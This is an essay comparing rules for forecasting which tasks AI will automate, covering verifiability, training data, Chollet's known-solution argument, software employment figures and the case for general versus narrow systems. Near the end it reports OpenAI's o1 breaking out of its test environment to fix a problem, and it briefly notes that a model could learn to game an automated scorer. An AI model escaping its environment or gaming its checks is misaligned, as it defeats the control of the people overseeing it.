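The rule also covers only quick tasks. It implies that they are easy to automate, but not that slow ones are hard, so it gives no forecast for chess or mathematics. Anyone who took it as the limit of what AI could do would have been badly wrong about both.

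### The amount of training data

In a 2016 essay for Edge, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross proposed that good data matters more than new methods. He compared the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind six well-known advances. Google's translation breakthrough of 2005, for example, used a 17-year-old algorithm and text collected the same year. On average, the algorithms were about 18 years old at the time of the advance, and the datasets were less than three. A forecaster should therefore watch for large new datasets.

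All six cases are successes, so they can't show how often a large dataset leads to nothing. The comparison also leaves out computing power, which matters a great deal in at least one case. The essay credits Deep Blue's victory to a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games, but the machine's strength came mainly from its custom chips. AlphaZero later learned chess without any human games.

Gary Marcus gave a reason to expect the rule to fail on some tasks. He argued that neural networks work out new answers from similar old ones, so the situations they meet in use need to resemble those in training. More data helps less if new situations keep arising that nobody has recorded. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* adds that researchers who believe in data and general methods tend to cite chess, Go, vision and language, where the right answer is often clear. Data scientists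 who tried to apply machine learning to car loans struggled even to define what the program should predict.

### How easily a machine's answers can be checked

Two rules from 2025 depend on whether there is a clear right answer. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the fact that some problems are much easier to check than to solve, such as a sudoku. Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, had worked on models trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program makes many attempts and a score tells it which ones to learn from. He proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and called this the verifier's law. A task is verifiable in his sense to the extent that

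- everyone agrees on what a good solution is,
- checking one takes seconds,
- a computer can check many at once,
- the check closely tracks real quality, and
- it can rank solutions as better or worse, and not only pass or fail them.

One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a given size. A computer can quickly check whether each arrangement is better than the last, so a program can improve by making a huge number of guesses. By contrast, anyone can invent a new diet in a moment, but it takes years to find out whether it helps people.

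In *Verifiability*, published in November of that year, Karpathy reached a similar rule by asking what a program can practise. To practise a task, the program must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and have each one scored automatically. He contrasts this with 1980s computing, when a forecaster would have asked whether someone could specify a job's steps exactly. That older test is essentially how economists define routine work.

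Wei's evidence for his law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But he also says that a hard-to-check benchmark is unlikely to become popular, so popular benchmarks include almost no hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The law is also difficult to refute, because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve" and Wei gives no scale for verifiability. His more specific forecast is easier to test. He expects that within the next few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

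### The rules applied to six tasks

The table shows a reasonable reading of what each rule would have implied. In the table, the checking rule covers how easily a machine can practise a task as well as how easily someone can judge the result.

| Task | One second of thought | Training data | Ease of checking | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | No forecast | Early: many recorded games | Early: exact rules and a clear winner | A program beat the champion in 1997 |
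| Translation | No forecast | Early, for languages with a lot of text | Late: many acceptable answers, and people have to judge them | Close to professionals on news sentences by 2018 |
| Driving | Soon, at least for quick judgements | Early for ordinary traffic, late for rare events | Late: practice on real roads is slow and dangerous | Driverless taxis in San Francisco by 2024, still in trouble at roadworks in 2026 |
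| Folding laundry | Soon, if handling cloth counts as a mental task | Late: few recordings of hands at work | Late: easy to judge but slow to practise | Not up to a shop employee's standard by early 2023 |
| Olympiad mathematics | No forecast | Late: few past problems | Early: a computer can check final answers and formal proofs | Gold in 2025 |
| Writing a good novel | No forecast | Early: a vast number of novels | Late: no agreed test | No agreed success by December 2026 |

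Ng's rule gives usable forecasts for driving and perhaps laundry, but both were too optimistic. The data rule fits four of the six tasks and fails on Olympiad mathematics and novels. The checking rule fits five and fails on translation, which machines learned mainly by imitating human translators. Karpathy allows for imitation but considers it a weaker method than practice.

Five out of six is weak evidence. Tossing a coin for each task would do at least that well about 11% of the time, and Wei and Karpathy already knew nearly all these results when they wrote. A rule is easy to fit to past results, especially when we have some choice in how to apply it. Laundry, for instance, would count against the checking rule if we considered only how easy it is to see that a shirt is folded.

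The novel is also a doubtful success for the rule. Without an agreed test for a good novel, it is hard both to train a machine to write one and to establish that it has. The tasks that are easiest to check will therefore dominate any list of AI's achievements, even if AI is improving just as quickly at others.

The mathematics of 2026 is a fairer test because it came after both rules. AI solved a series of famous open problems that year, as the checking rule would have suggested, though most of the surveyed experts did not expect it. The fit is imperfect because Wei's conditions call for checks that take seconds and can rank partial solutions, while the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines and is either right or wrong. Still, these results are much better evidence than any of the cases in the table.

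None of the three rules refers to general intelligence. Results in chess and number theory are both easy to check, but a narrow program mastered chess, while broad models solved the open problems in number theory. We may be able to use the checking rule to predict which tasks AI will do soon, but not how general the successful system will be.

### What each rule predicts next

Ng's rule implies that the next jobs to be automated should be any that still consist of quick judgements by eye or ear, such as spotting damaged fruit on a conveyor belt. The rule does not cover most professional work.

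The data rule implies that household robots will improve soon after someone collects a large, varied dataset of hands doing housework. If the average gap in Edge's essay held, the improvement would come less than three years after the data. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* makes a similar case for language models, crediting all four of their big breakthroughs to new sources of data. But some data is slow to collect however much a company spends. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra repeats Arvind Narayanan's argument back to him that self-driving cars have to encounter failures on real roads to learn from them, and that people may not want to be the test subjects.

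If the checking rule is right, AI should solve more open problems in mathematics, make software faster and find better solutions to packing problems like the one with the hexagons. *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, a summary of one of Wei's talks, lists robotics, plumbing, hairdressing and languages with little written text among the areas where he expects slower progress. Karpathy expects creative and strategic work to lag. Narayanan agrees about creativity, which he calls "the epitome of an unverifiable task" in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He adds that even a correct forecast of what AI can do may be a poor guide to jobs, since machines came close to matching human translators nearly a decade ago and the number of translators has stayed roughly the same.

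This rule is harder to apply because how easy a task is to check can change. Wei notes that an answer key or a good set of software tests can make a laborious check quick. A company could do something similar for novels by training a program to predict readers' ratings and using its scores to reward a model that writes novels. But the model might then learn to write novels that score well but aren't good, and people would again be mistaking success on a narrow test for success at the task.

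The data and checking rules' predictions also differ most clearly for novels, because a machine has plenty of good ones to learn from but there is no reliable way to check the quality of those it writes. If readers who didn't know who wrote each novel soon rated machine-written ones as highly as prizewinners, that would support the data rule, unless developers had first found a good way to score novels automatically.

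## Could machine learning automate every task with a known solution?

Most people earn their living by doing things that somebody already knows how to do, such as reconciling accounts, handling a refund or adding a login page to a website. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, has argued since 2019 that machines can take over this kind of work without being intelligent. If he is right, companies could automate much of the economy without building a general intelligence, let alone a superintelligence.

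### The premises

Chollet has not set this out as a formal argument, but he gave most of its parts in two interviews, one in The Verge's *Why video games and board games aren’t a good measure of AI* (2019) and the other with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Put together, they come to this:

1. A machine can reach any level of skill at a task without intelligence, as long as people can describe the problem and its solution precisely or supply enough examples.
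2. Memorisation can therefore automate almost anything in a *static distribution*, a range of situations that does not change, so that training examples resemble what comes later.
3. A system needs intelligence only to deal with change, novelty and uncertainty.
4. Much paid work consists of tasks with known solutions, in situations that change little.
5. So machine learning can automate much paid work without general intelligence.

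Chollet asserts the first three but is much less sure of the fourth. When Patel asked whether most jobs were like this, he said only "potentially", and he had just described software development as a job where "you're dealing with novelty all the time". The conclusion therefore depends on a claim about jobs that his theory of intelligence can't settle.

Chollet uses "memorisation" to cover stored programs as well as stored answers. A child who learns to add, he says, has memorised a small program that works on new numbers. He thought that the language models of 2024 relied on a large store of such programs, some of them narrower than they looked. His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. According to Chollet, models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at nine because they had stored particular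 cases and not the general method.

The first premise is almost trivially true if data is unlimited, but it doesn't account for how much data a task requires. Chollet told The Verge that the amount needed grows combinatorially with the complexity of the task. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play with only 16 of the game's characters, and could not handle the full set of more than 100. Each match uses ten different characters. There are 8,008 ways to choose ten from 16, and about 17 trillion ways to choose ten from 100. A learner needs far fewer examples if it can work out unfamiliar combinations from their familiar parts, but that requires more than memorisation.

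Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, made a bolder version of the argument in a 2025 interview with Patel. Douglas said that "the current suite of algorithms are sufficient to automate white collar work" if companies collect enough of the right data. Bricken expected this within five years, even if AI research stalled and the models never became generally intelligent. Both thought white-collar salaries total so much that automation would be worth paying for even if developers had to teach the model each task separately. Anthropic sells such models, which is a reason for some caution. But anyone can check their prediction about cost in 2030, and it doesn't depend on Chollet's definition of intelligence.

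### From recordings to a trained worker

In the Chollet interview, Patel described a scenario in which developers record the screen of every remote worker. They then train a model to predict the worker's next action, such as a click, a keystroke or a message. This is much like training a language model to predict the next word. The model would do what workers usually did in similar situations, including their usual mistakes.

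The next step is reinforcement learning, in which a checker scores the model's attempts at whole tasks. Douglas suggested scoring a website by whether it works, whether it stays up and whether people like it. Results like these are easier to judge than each small step that led to them.

But the model has to succeed occasionally, or it has nothing to learn from. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If it first learns to imitate people, and this raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will succeed about once in eight attempts, which is often enough to learn from.

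Companies already do something like this. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments where AI models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. *Automation's Asymptote*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, quotes his view that reinforcement learning is a way to manufacture data, because attempts that pass the check become new examples for the model to predict. The model still needs a great many expert demonstrations in every field it is meant to master.

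Collecting these could be slow. Suppose training takes a million recordings of a task. If 100,000 people each do the task five times a day, they will produce a million recordings in two days. If 500 people each do it four times a year, they will need 500 years. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that gathering millions of examples of every job would take years or decades, and concludes that data shortages would slow rapid progress but not prevent it. Even a slowdown, though, may be enough to make Douglas and Bricken's five-year forecast wrong for some work. Common office tasks could be automated within five years, while long projects in small professions could take much longer.

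### Three meanings of "known solution"

The range of work the argument covers depends on what counts as a known solution. People may have a procedure they can write down, examples of good work, or only a way to check an answer.

Written procedures cover fewer tasks than any other kind of known solution. A payroll calculation, for example, follows published rules that a programmer can turn into ordinary software. Machine learning helps mainly with messy inputs, such as scanned forms. Economists call work that follows explicit rules "routine", and computers have done much of it for decades.

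Machines can learn many more tasks from examples than people can write out rules for, including translation and driving, which people do well without being able to state all the rules. A machine that learns only by imitation will usually be about as good as the people it imitates, and only in situations like the ones they faced.

Some tasks can be checked reliably even though nobody has ever done them. Until November 2026, no one had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to show a machine, but the Lean proof checker could have confirmed one. Such tasks don't meet Chollet's condition that people can describe both the problem and its solution. Yet reinforcement learning works on them the same way it works on bookkeeping. AlphaZero became stronger at Go than any human without studying any human games.

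If a reliable check is enough for machine learning to automate a task, then it can't be limited to tasks with known solutions in a way that excludes discovery, which is what people who propose that limit usually intend. By December 2025 Chollet's own organisation, ARC Prize, had dropped the requirement that the solution be known. It wrote that AI can reliably automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and the tasks give feedback that a machine can verify. *ARC Prize 2025* added that what the best models knew still limited their reasoning. The mathematics of 2026 fits both statements fairly well. The theorems were new, but several of the proofs joined existing ideas that nobody had combined.

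The claim that machine learning can automate only checkable tasks is therefore much less reassuring than the claim that it can automate only tasks with known solutions. Checkable tasks include some of the most advanced science, and perhaps parts of AI research, but not ordinary work whose quality is hard to judge, such as comforting a bereaved customer.

### How far do the common tasks go?

Even if developers can automate any task they have data for, they have to decide where to stop. Imagine an economy with 10,000 types of task, in which the second most common type comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in a long text fall in roughly this way, though nobody has shown that tasks do. The share of all occurrences that the *k* most common types account for is

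$$S(k)=\frac{1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1k}{1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac{1}{10{,}000}}$$

If a job consists of 20 steps drawn independently from this list, the chance that the machine can do all of them is $S(k)^{20}$.

| Task types automated | Share of occurrences covered | 20-step jobs fully covered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 93% | 23% |
| 9,500 | 99.5% | 90% |

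Automating the 1,000 most common types of task covers about three-quarters of what people do, but almost every job still needs a person for some of its 20 steps, about five on average. After that, each doubling of the number of types automated adds only about seven percentage points to the share covered.

Assuming that steps are independent probably makes complete automation look harder than it is. Rare steps tend to occur together. An unusual insurance claim, for example, is unusual in several ways. If the steps in each job were either all common or all rare, the 1,000 most common types of step would fully cover 76% of jobs instead of 0.5%. The true share must be between these two figures.

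The calculation also assumes that training a model on some tasks doesn't help it with others. If training on the top 1,000 types also let it do half of the remaining work, it would cover 88% of occurrences, but still only about 8% of 20-step jobs.

Mistakes on rare cases may also do more damage. If a mistake on any of the 9,000 less common types does ten times as much damage as a mistake on a common one, those types account for about 75% of the possible damage, even though they make up only 24% of the work. A company can hand these cases to a person, provided the machine can detect that it may not handle them correctly and there is time to wait. An insurance claim can usually wait a few hours, but a car approaching a closed freeway lane has to respond right away, which is one reason why good average performance has not been enough in driving.

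Douglas and Bricken answer part of this well by pointing out that a task that is rare for each worker can be common across the economy. If people carried out a billion tasks a day in this imaginary economy, the 5,000th most common type would still come up about 20,000 times a day. A company that sells one model to everybody could afford to collect data for it, even though no single employer could. In the passage MBI Deep Dives quotes, Patel similarly argues that machines need far more practice than people, but that this may not matter for much office work, because the company pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses.

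### Is every working day new?

Chollet's main objection to the idea that models could replace whole workers is that every day is full of things nobody has prepared for. Patel asked him to name the first thing in a programmer's job that would reveal that the programmer was a language model. Chollet suggested sending it an ARC puzzle. When Patel said the example had to be part of the job, Chollet repeated that the job involves novelty all the time. He thought an employer would notice "probably on the first day", but he didn't name a task from the job.

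Chollet did give an example of novelty from outside programming, which was that Patel had never been in that room or interviewed him before. The word "novelty" can easily mislead here, because even in a new room Patel was already familiar with chairs, microphones and sceptical guests. A new combination of familiar things can still belong to a static distribution, just as a sentence nobody has written before can still be ordinary English. Chollet accepts that interpolating between known examples can be creative and that people do a lot of it. He says only that it can't deal with every kind of novelty.

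Programming now provides better evidence than either of them had. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased the lines of code written about eightfold. Agents clearly get through more than the first day. But in another dataset, from open-source developers who chose to share their logs, developers kept only 44% of the agents' code in the version they saved. Code from developers who left nearly everything to the agent introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code that people wrote alone.

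Patel has since moved closer to Chollet on one point. Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, summarises Patel's view that AI can't replace most white-collar workers until it can keep learning on the job, which Patel considers an unsolved problem. A new employee gradually learns which customer always pays late and which figures the manager distrusts, and recordings from other companies don't contain these facts. A machine might keep notes, as the models that play ARC-AGI-3 do, but notes are a poor substitute for practice when the lesson is a skill. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site who co-wrote the "AI 2027" forecast also doubted that companies could automate white-collar work on a large scale without further progress in AI, but thought Patel was wrong to say that reinforcement learning can't resemble human learning.

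In his December 2025 essay, Patel adds that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, purpose-built practice environments are pointless. This is a problem for anyone who pays for such environments and also expects a human-like learner soon. It is less of a problem for Douglas and Bricken, who claim only that training models on one skill at a time would be worth the money.

### What happens when the work changes

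A job can also change after it is recorded. Suppose 1% of the steps change every month and the developer retrains the model every three months. Just before each update, about 3% of the steps are out of date, so a 20-step job has only a 54% chance of containing no outdated steps.

Chollet says animals evolved intelligence to cope with change. Many insects, he says, manage with behaviour that is fixed in their genes, and people would too if the world were predictable enough. But a company, unlike an insect, can pay intelligent people to update its model. When a tax rule changes, one team can work out the new procedure and teach it to every copy of the model. The work still needs intelligence, but it may need a few dozen people instead of a hundred thousand.

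This works best when a change is the same for everyone, and it works badly when the change affects only one office, such as when a new manager wants the reports done differently. Also, once machines have taken over a job, nobody is producing new recordings of people doing it, so someone has to invent the new method before there is anything to imitate. A reliable checker would help, since the model could then find a method by trial and error.

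The fourth premise is therefore too crude. The share of work that changes matters less than whether the same change affects everyone at once and whether a machine can detect when it has adapted correctly.

### If it covers everything, is it general?

In one reply, Patel accepted Chollet's description of the models and asked why it mattered. He argued that a model trained on everything people do at work could do all of it. When Chollet agreed that larger models learn more general ways of reasoning, Patel asked, "But then isn't that intelligence?"

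Chollet argued that machine learning could not automate every such task, because the space of possible skills is infinite. A system that has learned millions of skills has still covered almost none of that space, while a generally intelligent being can learn any skill in it from very little data. This argument is consistent with his definition of intelligence, but most employers need only a finite range of skills.

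Later in the conversation, however, Chollet conceded that training gives a model some ability to generalise. A model has a limited number of parameters, so it can't store every skill separately, and training forces it to build new skills out of pieces it already has. He also agreed that larger models learn new patterns from fewer examples because they have more of these pieces. If so, teaching a model more known tasks makes it better at learning unknown ones, at least when the new tasks resemble the old.

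Patel's example was Google's Gemini 1.5, which learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers from a dictionary and a grammar book. Chollet assumed that it had found a suitable template in its training data. That is possible, but if any success can be explained this way, no success could be evidence of intelligence. His puzzles were a fairer test, because he had said in advance what failure on them would mean. After models passed the first version, he wrote that passing requires "non-zero fluid intelligence" and something beyond memorised skill (quoted in Willison, 2025). But in 2026 he told Fast Company that models struggled with unfamiliar games because they were "reliant on memorization and retrieval". Within six months of the games' release, models had improved sharply on them.

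It now looks doubtful that companies could automate most known tasks *without general intelligence*, because the cheapest known method is to train one model on almost everything, and such a model acquires some ability to adapt. This does not weaken the claim that they could do it *without superintelligence*, because a machine no more able than a competent clerk would be enough for most office jobs.

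A practical test of how general such a model has become is to compare its mistakes with those of human trainees in an occupation that developers deliberately left out of its training data. The model and the trainees would get the same manuals and the same few weeks of supervised work. A model that had only learned individual skills should do much worse than the trainees.

### Chollet's forecast about software engineers

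In June 2024, Patel asked Chollet to imagine a world five years ahead in which AI had automated remote jobs such as programming. Chollet answered that there would instead be more software engineers by then. His forecast can be checked in mid-2029.

So far he is right. The number of software developers in the United States rose 1.4%, from 1,693,800 in 2024 (O*NET OnLine, *National Employment Trends*) to 1,717,800 in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*). The Bureau expects a further 10% increase by 2035, although a year earlier it projected 16% over ten years. *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) puts the number at a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. This total is much higher, probably because it comes from a different survey, but it also shows growth.

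However, growth has slowed in a wider group of occupations that depend on programming. Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto studied this group in *AI and Coder Employment* (2026) and found that its employment grew by almost 5% a year before ChatGPT. They then calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of them as it expanded or shrank. Since ChatGPT, annual growth has been about three percentage points lower than in this scenario. Crane and Soto warn that the mix of tasks within these occupations may also be changing, which could exaggerate the effect.

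Chollet argued that models couldn't develop software for a problem they had never seen, and that if they could, "you would not need software engineers anymore". He may be right that engineers will still be needed, but for other reasons. Bessen's explanation is that cheaper software creates more demand. By his figures, output per developer has grown by 6.0% a year since 2022, up from 3.9% a year over the previous two decades, but the output of software has grown by about 9.3% a year, so employers need more developers. Narayanan and Kapoor add that agents speed up writing code but not deciding what to build or answering for the result. In the study that found eight times as much code, developers released only 30% more software. Both explanations could hold even if models can write quite original programs, so a rising number of developers is weak evidence that they can't.

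The changes within the profession are more relevant to the known-solution argument. US statisticians count "computer programmers", who mostly write code to someone else's specification, separately from developers, who design systems. International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026) reports that the Bureau expects the number of programmers to fall by 7% between 2025 and 2035, partly because of AI. We would expect this if machines first take over work that comes with a clear description, though Bessen notes that the occupation had been shrinking for decades before language models. The same article cites Stanford research that found employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 20% since 2024. Meanwhile, senior roles accounted for 71% of the growth in advertised developer jobs in the year to May 2026, according to UA.News' *US developer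 job openings rise nearly 15% despite AI*.

The forecast would fail only if the number of developers dropped below its 2024 level by mid-2029. On the official count, that would take a fall of about 1.4% from the 2025 figure. Bessen describes a similar fall in textiles, where employment grew for more than a century while machines removed most of the labour from each yard of cloth, then fell once people had enough clothes. He sees no sign yet that people have all the software they want. He also says that jobs would disappear if companies could produce software with no human labour, but that for the near future they still need people to design new products and check that they work.

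## If narrow systems can do the work, why build general ones?

Even if narrow systems could do most paid work, they might not stay in use for long. Companies may still build more general and capable systems because those systems cost less, work better or are easier to sell.

### Drexler's alternative to a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a future in which many AI systems together can do almost anything people ask, although no single system can. He called this "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing an engine part, and then stops. Some services develop new ones. If a hospital wanted a program to schedule its operating theatres, one service would work out what the staff needed, others would design and build the program, and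 others would test it and collect complaints.

Drexler expected AI services to reach a "superintelligent level" and to automate AI research as well, but he wanted to avoid a single agent that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals in the world. A service could have knowledge beyond its task, as long as it used that knowledge only for the task. He thought a translation service, for example, would do better if it knew a lot of psychology, history and chemistry. A large language model could provide such a service, although it isn't a narrow system.

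In Drexler's view, customers would have no strong reason to want the single agent, because the services could do anything for them that the agent could. Developers could also test each part separately and have independently built systems check one another. And the machine that does the work doesn't have to be the one that learns. A thousand self-driving cars that send their recordings to one development centre gather experience a thousand times as fast as a car that learns alone, and engineers can test the new software before any car uses it.

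Drexler doubted that anyone would gain much by training one system on tasks as different as conversation, driving and AI research. So far he has been right about driving, since Waymo's software only drives, but he was wrong about the other two. Broadly trained models hold conversations, and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the company's newest models.

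The largest mathematical projects of 2026 were a little like Drexler's services, with up to 10,000 agents working together, but the agents all ran the same model. If one copy of a model misses a mistake, another may well miss it too, so these groups lacked the independent checks that Drexler was counting on.

He conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Anyone with such capable services could use them to build such an agent, and he thought somebody probably would unless others prevented it, because so many people dream of creating one. His argument that an agent has no extra practical value doesn't apply to people who want one for its own sake.

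### From giving advice to acting

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had earlier suggested that advanced AI could be a *tool*, like Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but leaves the driver to decide what to do. An *agent* would make the same calculation and then drive the route itself.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will win commercially, because a person who has to approve every step becomes the slowest part of the process. If people account for a share *h* of the time and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

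$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}$$

When *h* is one half, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. People may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where each player has a chess program, people at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, Branwen writes, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

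Branwen also argues that machines learn better when they can act. Suppose a drug becomes toxic at some dose between 1 and 1,000 milligrams. A program that receives results for randomly chosen doses will probably need more than a thousand results to find the exact threshold. A program that chooses its own doses can start at 500, move to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and finish after about ten tests. Branwen applies the same reasoning to other choices, such as which training examples to study and how long to think about a question. An agent can also choose to do nothing, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, it should never do worse than a tool.

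This is a good argument against forbidding programs from making any choices. It is much weaker against Drexler, because a program that only translates can still select its own training examples. The commercial argument is harder to answer, but its strength depends on how much speed matters. A trading firm can lose money by waiting a second for a person's approval, while an architect can easily wait a day. Branwen accepts that laws and the fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to use them to continue.

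*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool's advice may itself lead to an agent. If someone asks an AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have, the AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it do the work. This can happen even if the AI doesn't want anything.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says companies build agents partly because customers are already asking for them. It also describes OpenAI's o1 breaking out of its environment during a test to fix something that wasn't working. Training a model to get results can evidently make it do things nobody asked for, so developers may end up with a model that is more of an agent than they intended.

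### General methods can produce narrow systems

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers keep making the mistake of building their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but computing power keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, eventually overtake the hand-built program. Suppose expert rules improve a program as much as eight times the computing power would. If the price of computing halves every two years, a program without the rules catches up after six years and then pulls ahead, unless somebody keeps adding rules.

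"The Bitter Lesson" is about general methods, though people often cite it as a reason to expect general systems. AlphaZero's method, for example, was fairly general, but each network it trained could play only one game. Sutton's argument supports a single model for everything only if training on one task helps with others, or if sharing a model saves money. The first condition holds for much work with language, but nobody has shown that it holds everywhere.

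### Where specialists have lasted

DeepMind's AlphaFold is probably the best example of a narrow system doing important work. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its function depends on the shape the chain folds into. AlphaFold compares the chain with related ones from other species. If two positions tend to change together as species evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of the contact often requires a matching change on the other. The network combines these clues with what it has learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment.

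*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper and colleagues, 2021) reports that in an international contest in 2020, AlphaFold's median error for protein backbones was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. A general agent that needs a structure can run AlphaFold, so general models may make this narrow system more useful instead of replacing it.

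Breast screening is a more ordinary case. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. For the other half, an AI program scored each mammogram for risk, sent the riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

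Women in the AI group also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but this difference was not statistically significant. The rate of these cancers matters because screening failed to catch them in time, while some of the extra cancers that screening finds may grow too slowly to do harm. Radiologists still made the decisions, so the trial didn't measure how well the program would do alone.

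Other specialized models lost their lead quickly. In 2023 Bloomberg trained a language model with 50 billion parameters on a mixture of financial and general text. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li et al.) found that GPT-4 beat Bloomberg's model on most of the financial tests compared, though not at picking out the names of people and companies.

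The same thing happened with medical exam questions. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model with extra medical training, had scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the US licensing exam. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without giving it extra medical training. For each question, their software found similar ones that GPT-4 had already solved and showed it its earlier reasoning. The software then asked the question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and took the most common choice.

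But Bucher and Martini (2024) found that small language models with extra training still beat GPT-4 and Claude Opus at sorting texts by sentiment, emotion or political position, at least when the large models saw no examples. Chess is the extreme case. After o3 won a tournament between general models in August 2025, Magnus Carlsen estimated its rating at about 1200, the level of a casual player. The chess engine Stockfish is about 2,500 points stronger and runs on a laptop. Later general models may play much better, but it is hard to see why anyone would pay to use one to choose chess moves. The small network that solves ARC puzzles has a similar cost advantage.

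General models replaced narrow systems in fields where most of the knowledge was available as text. Narrow systems lasted where the data came in another form, such as protein sequences or X-rays, or where users needed one simple question answered a great many times. This pattern is based on only a few well-known cases, though, and some narrow systems may have survived because no large company tried hard to replace them.

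### When is one model cheaper?

A specialist has a fixed cost for each task, while a general model has a large cost that its developer pays once. Suppose a specialist costs *F* to build. A general model costs *G* to train and *a* to adapt to each task, and each use costs *d* more than using the specialist, because the model is bigger. If there are *n* tasks and people use the system *m* times for each, the general model is cheaper overall when

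$$n\,(F-a-md)>G$$

The term in brackets is what the general model saves on each task. For illustration, suppose *G* is $1 billion, *F* is $2.1 million, *a* is $100,000 and *d* is one cent.

| Uses per task | Saving per task | Tasks needed to justify the general model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1.99 million | 503 |
| 100 million | $1 million | 1,000 |
| 200 million or more | None | It never pays |

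Specialized models therefore suit tasks that come up constantly, such as filtering spam, while a general model suits the many tasks that are each fairly rare. Few companies have 503 different tasks to automate, but a company that sells its model to thousands of customers can easily find that many.

Once a developer has spent the billion on a general model, adapting it saves money in this example on any task with fewer than 200 million uses, provided the developer charges little more than the running cost. Customers who would never have paid for a general model then have a good reason to use one. A society that wanted only narrow systems would have to stop the first developer, because almost everyone else would have an incentive to follow.

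General models can also make narrow systems cheaper to build by writing or labeling training examples, much as a language model supplied problems for AlphaProof. Many narrow systems may remain in use, but their developers would depend on a general model.

### Tools without general autonomy

If market pressure favours general agents, people who want to avoid them will need rules. Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed some in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He worries about systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would allow strong systems that lack at least one of these, such as AlphaFold, which is extremely good at its task but neither general nor autonomous.

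None of the three qualities is easy to measure, so Aguirre also proposed legal limits on computing power, including a maximum of $10^{27}$ calculations to train a model. Governments can enforce such a limit fairly well, because training at that scale takes many expensive chips. But IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ calculations, a tenth of Aguirre's limit. As training methods improve, regulators would have to keep lowering the limit and eventually monitor much smaller collections of chips.

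Autonomy is even harder to control. Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as doing the same calculation and differing only in whether the program displays the result or acts on it. Anyone who can run a capable tool can write a few lines of code to carry out each recommendation and request the next.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, wants to draw the line at agency. With colleagues, he proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories *θ* that could account for the data *D*, and another would use them to estimate the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x*:

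$$P(y\mid x,D)=\sum_{\theta}P(y\mid x,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid D)$$

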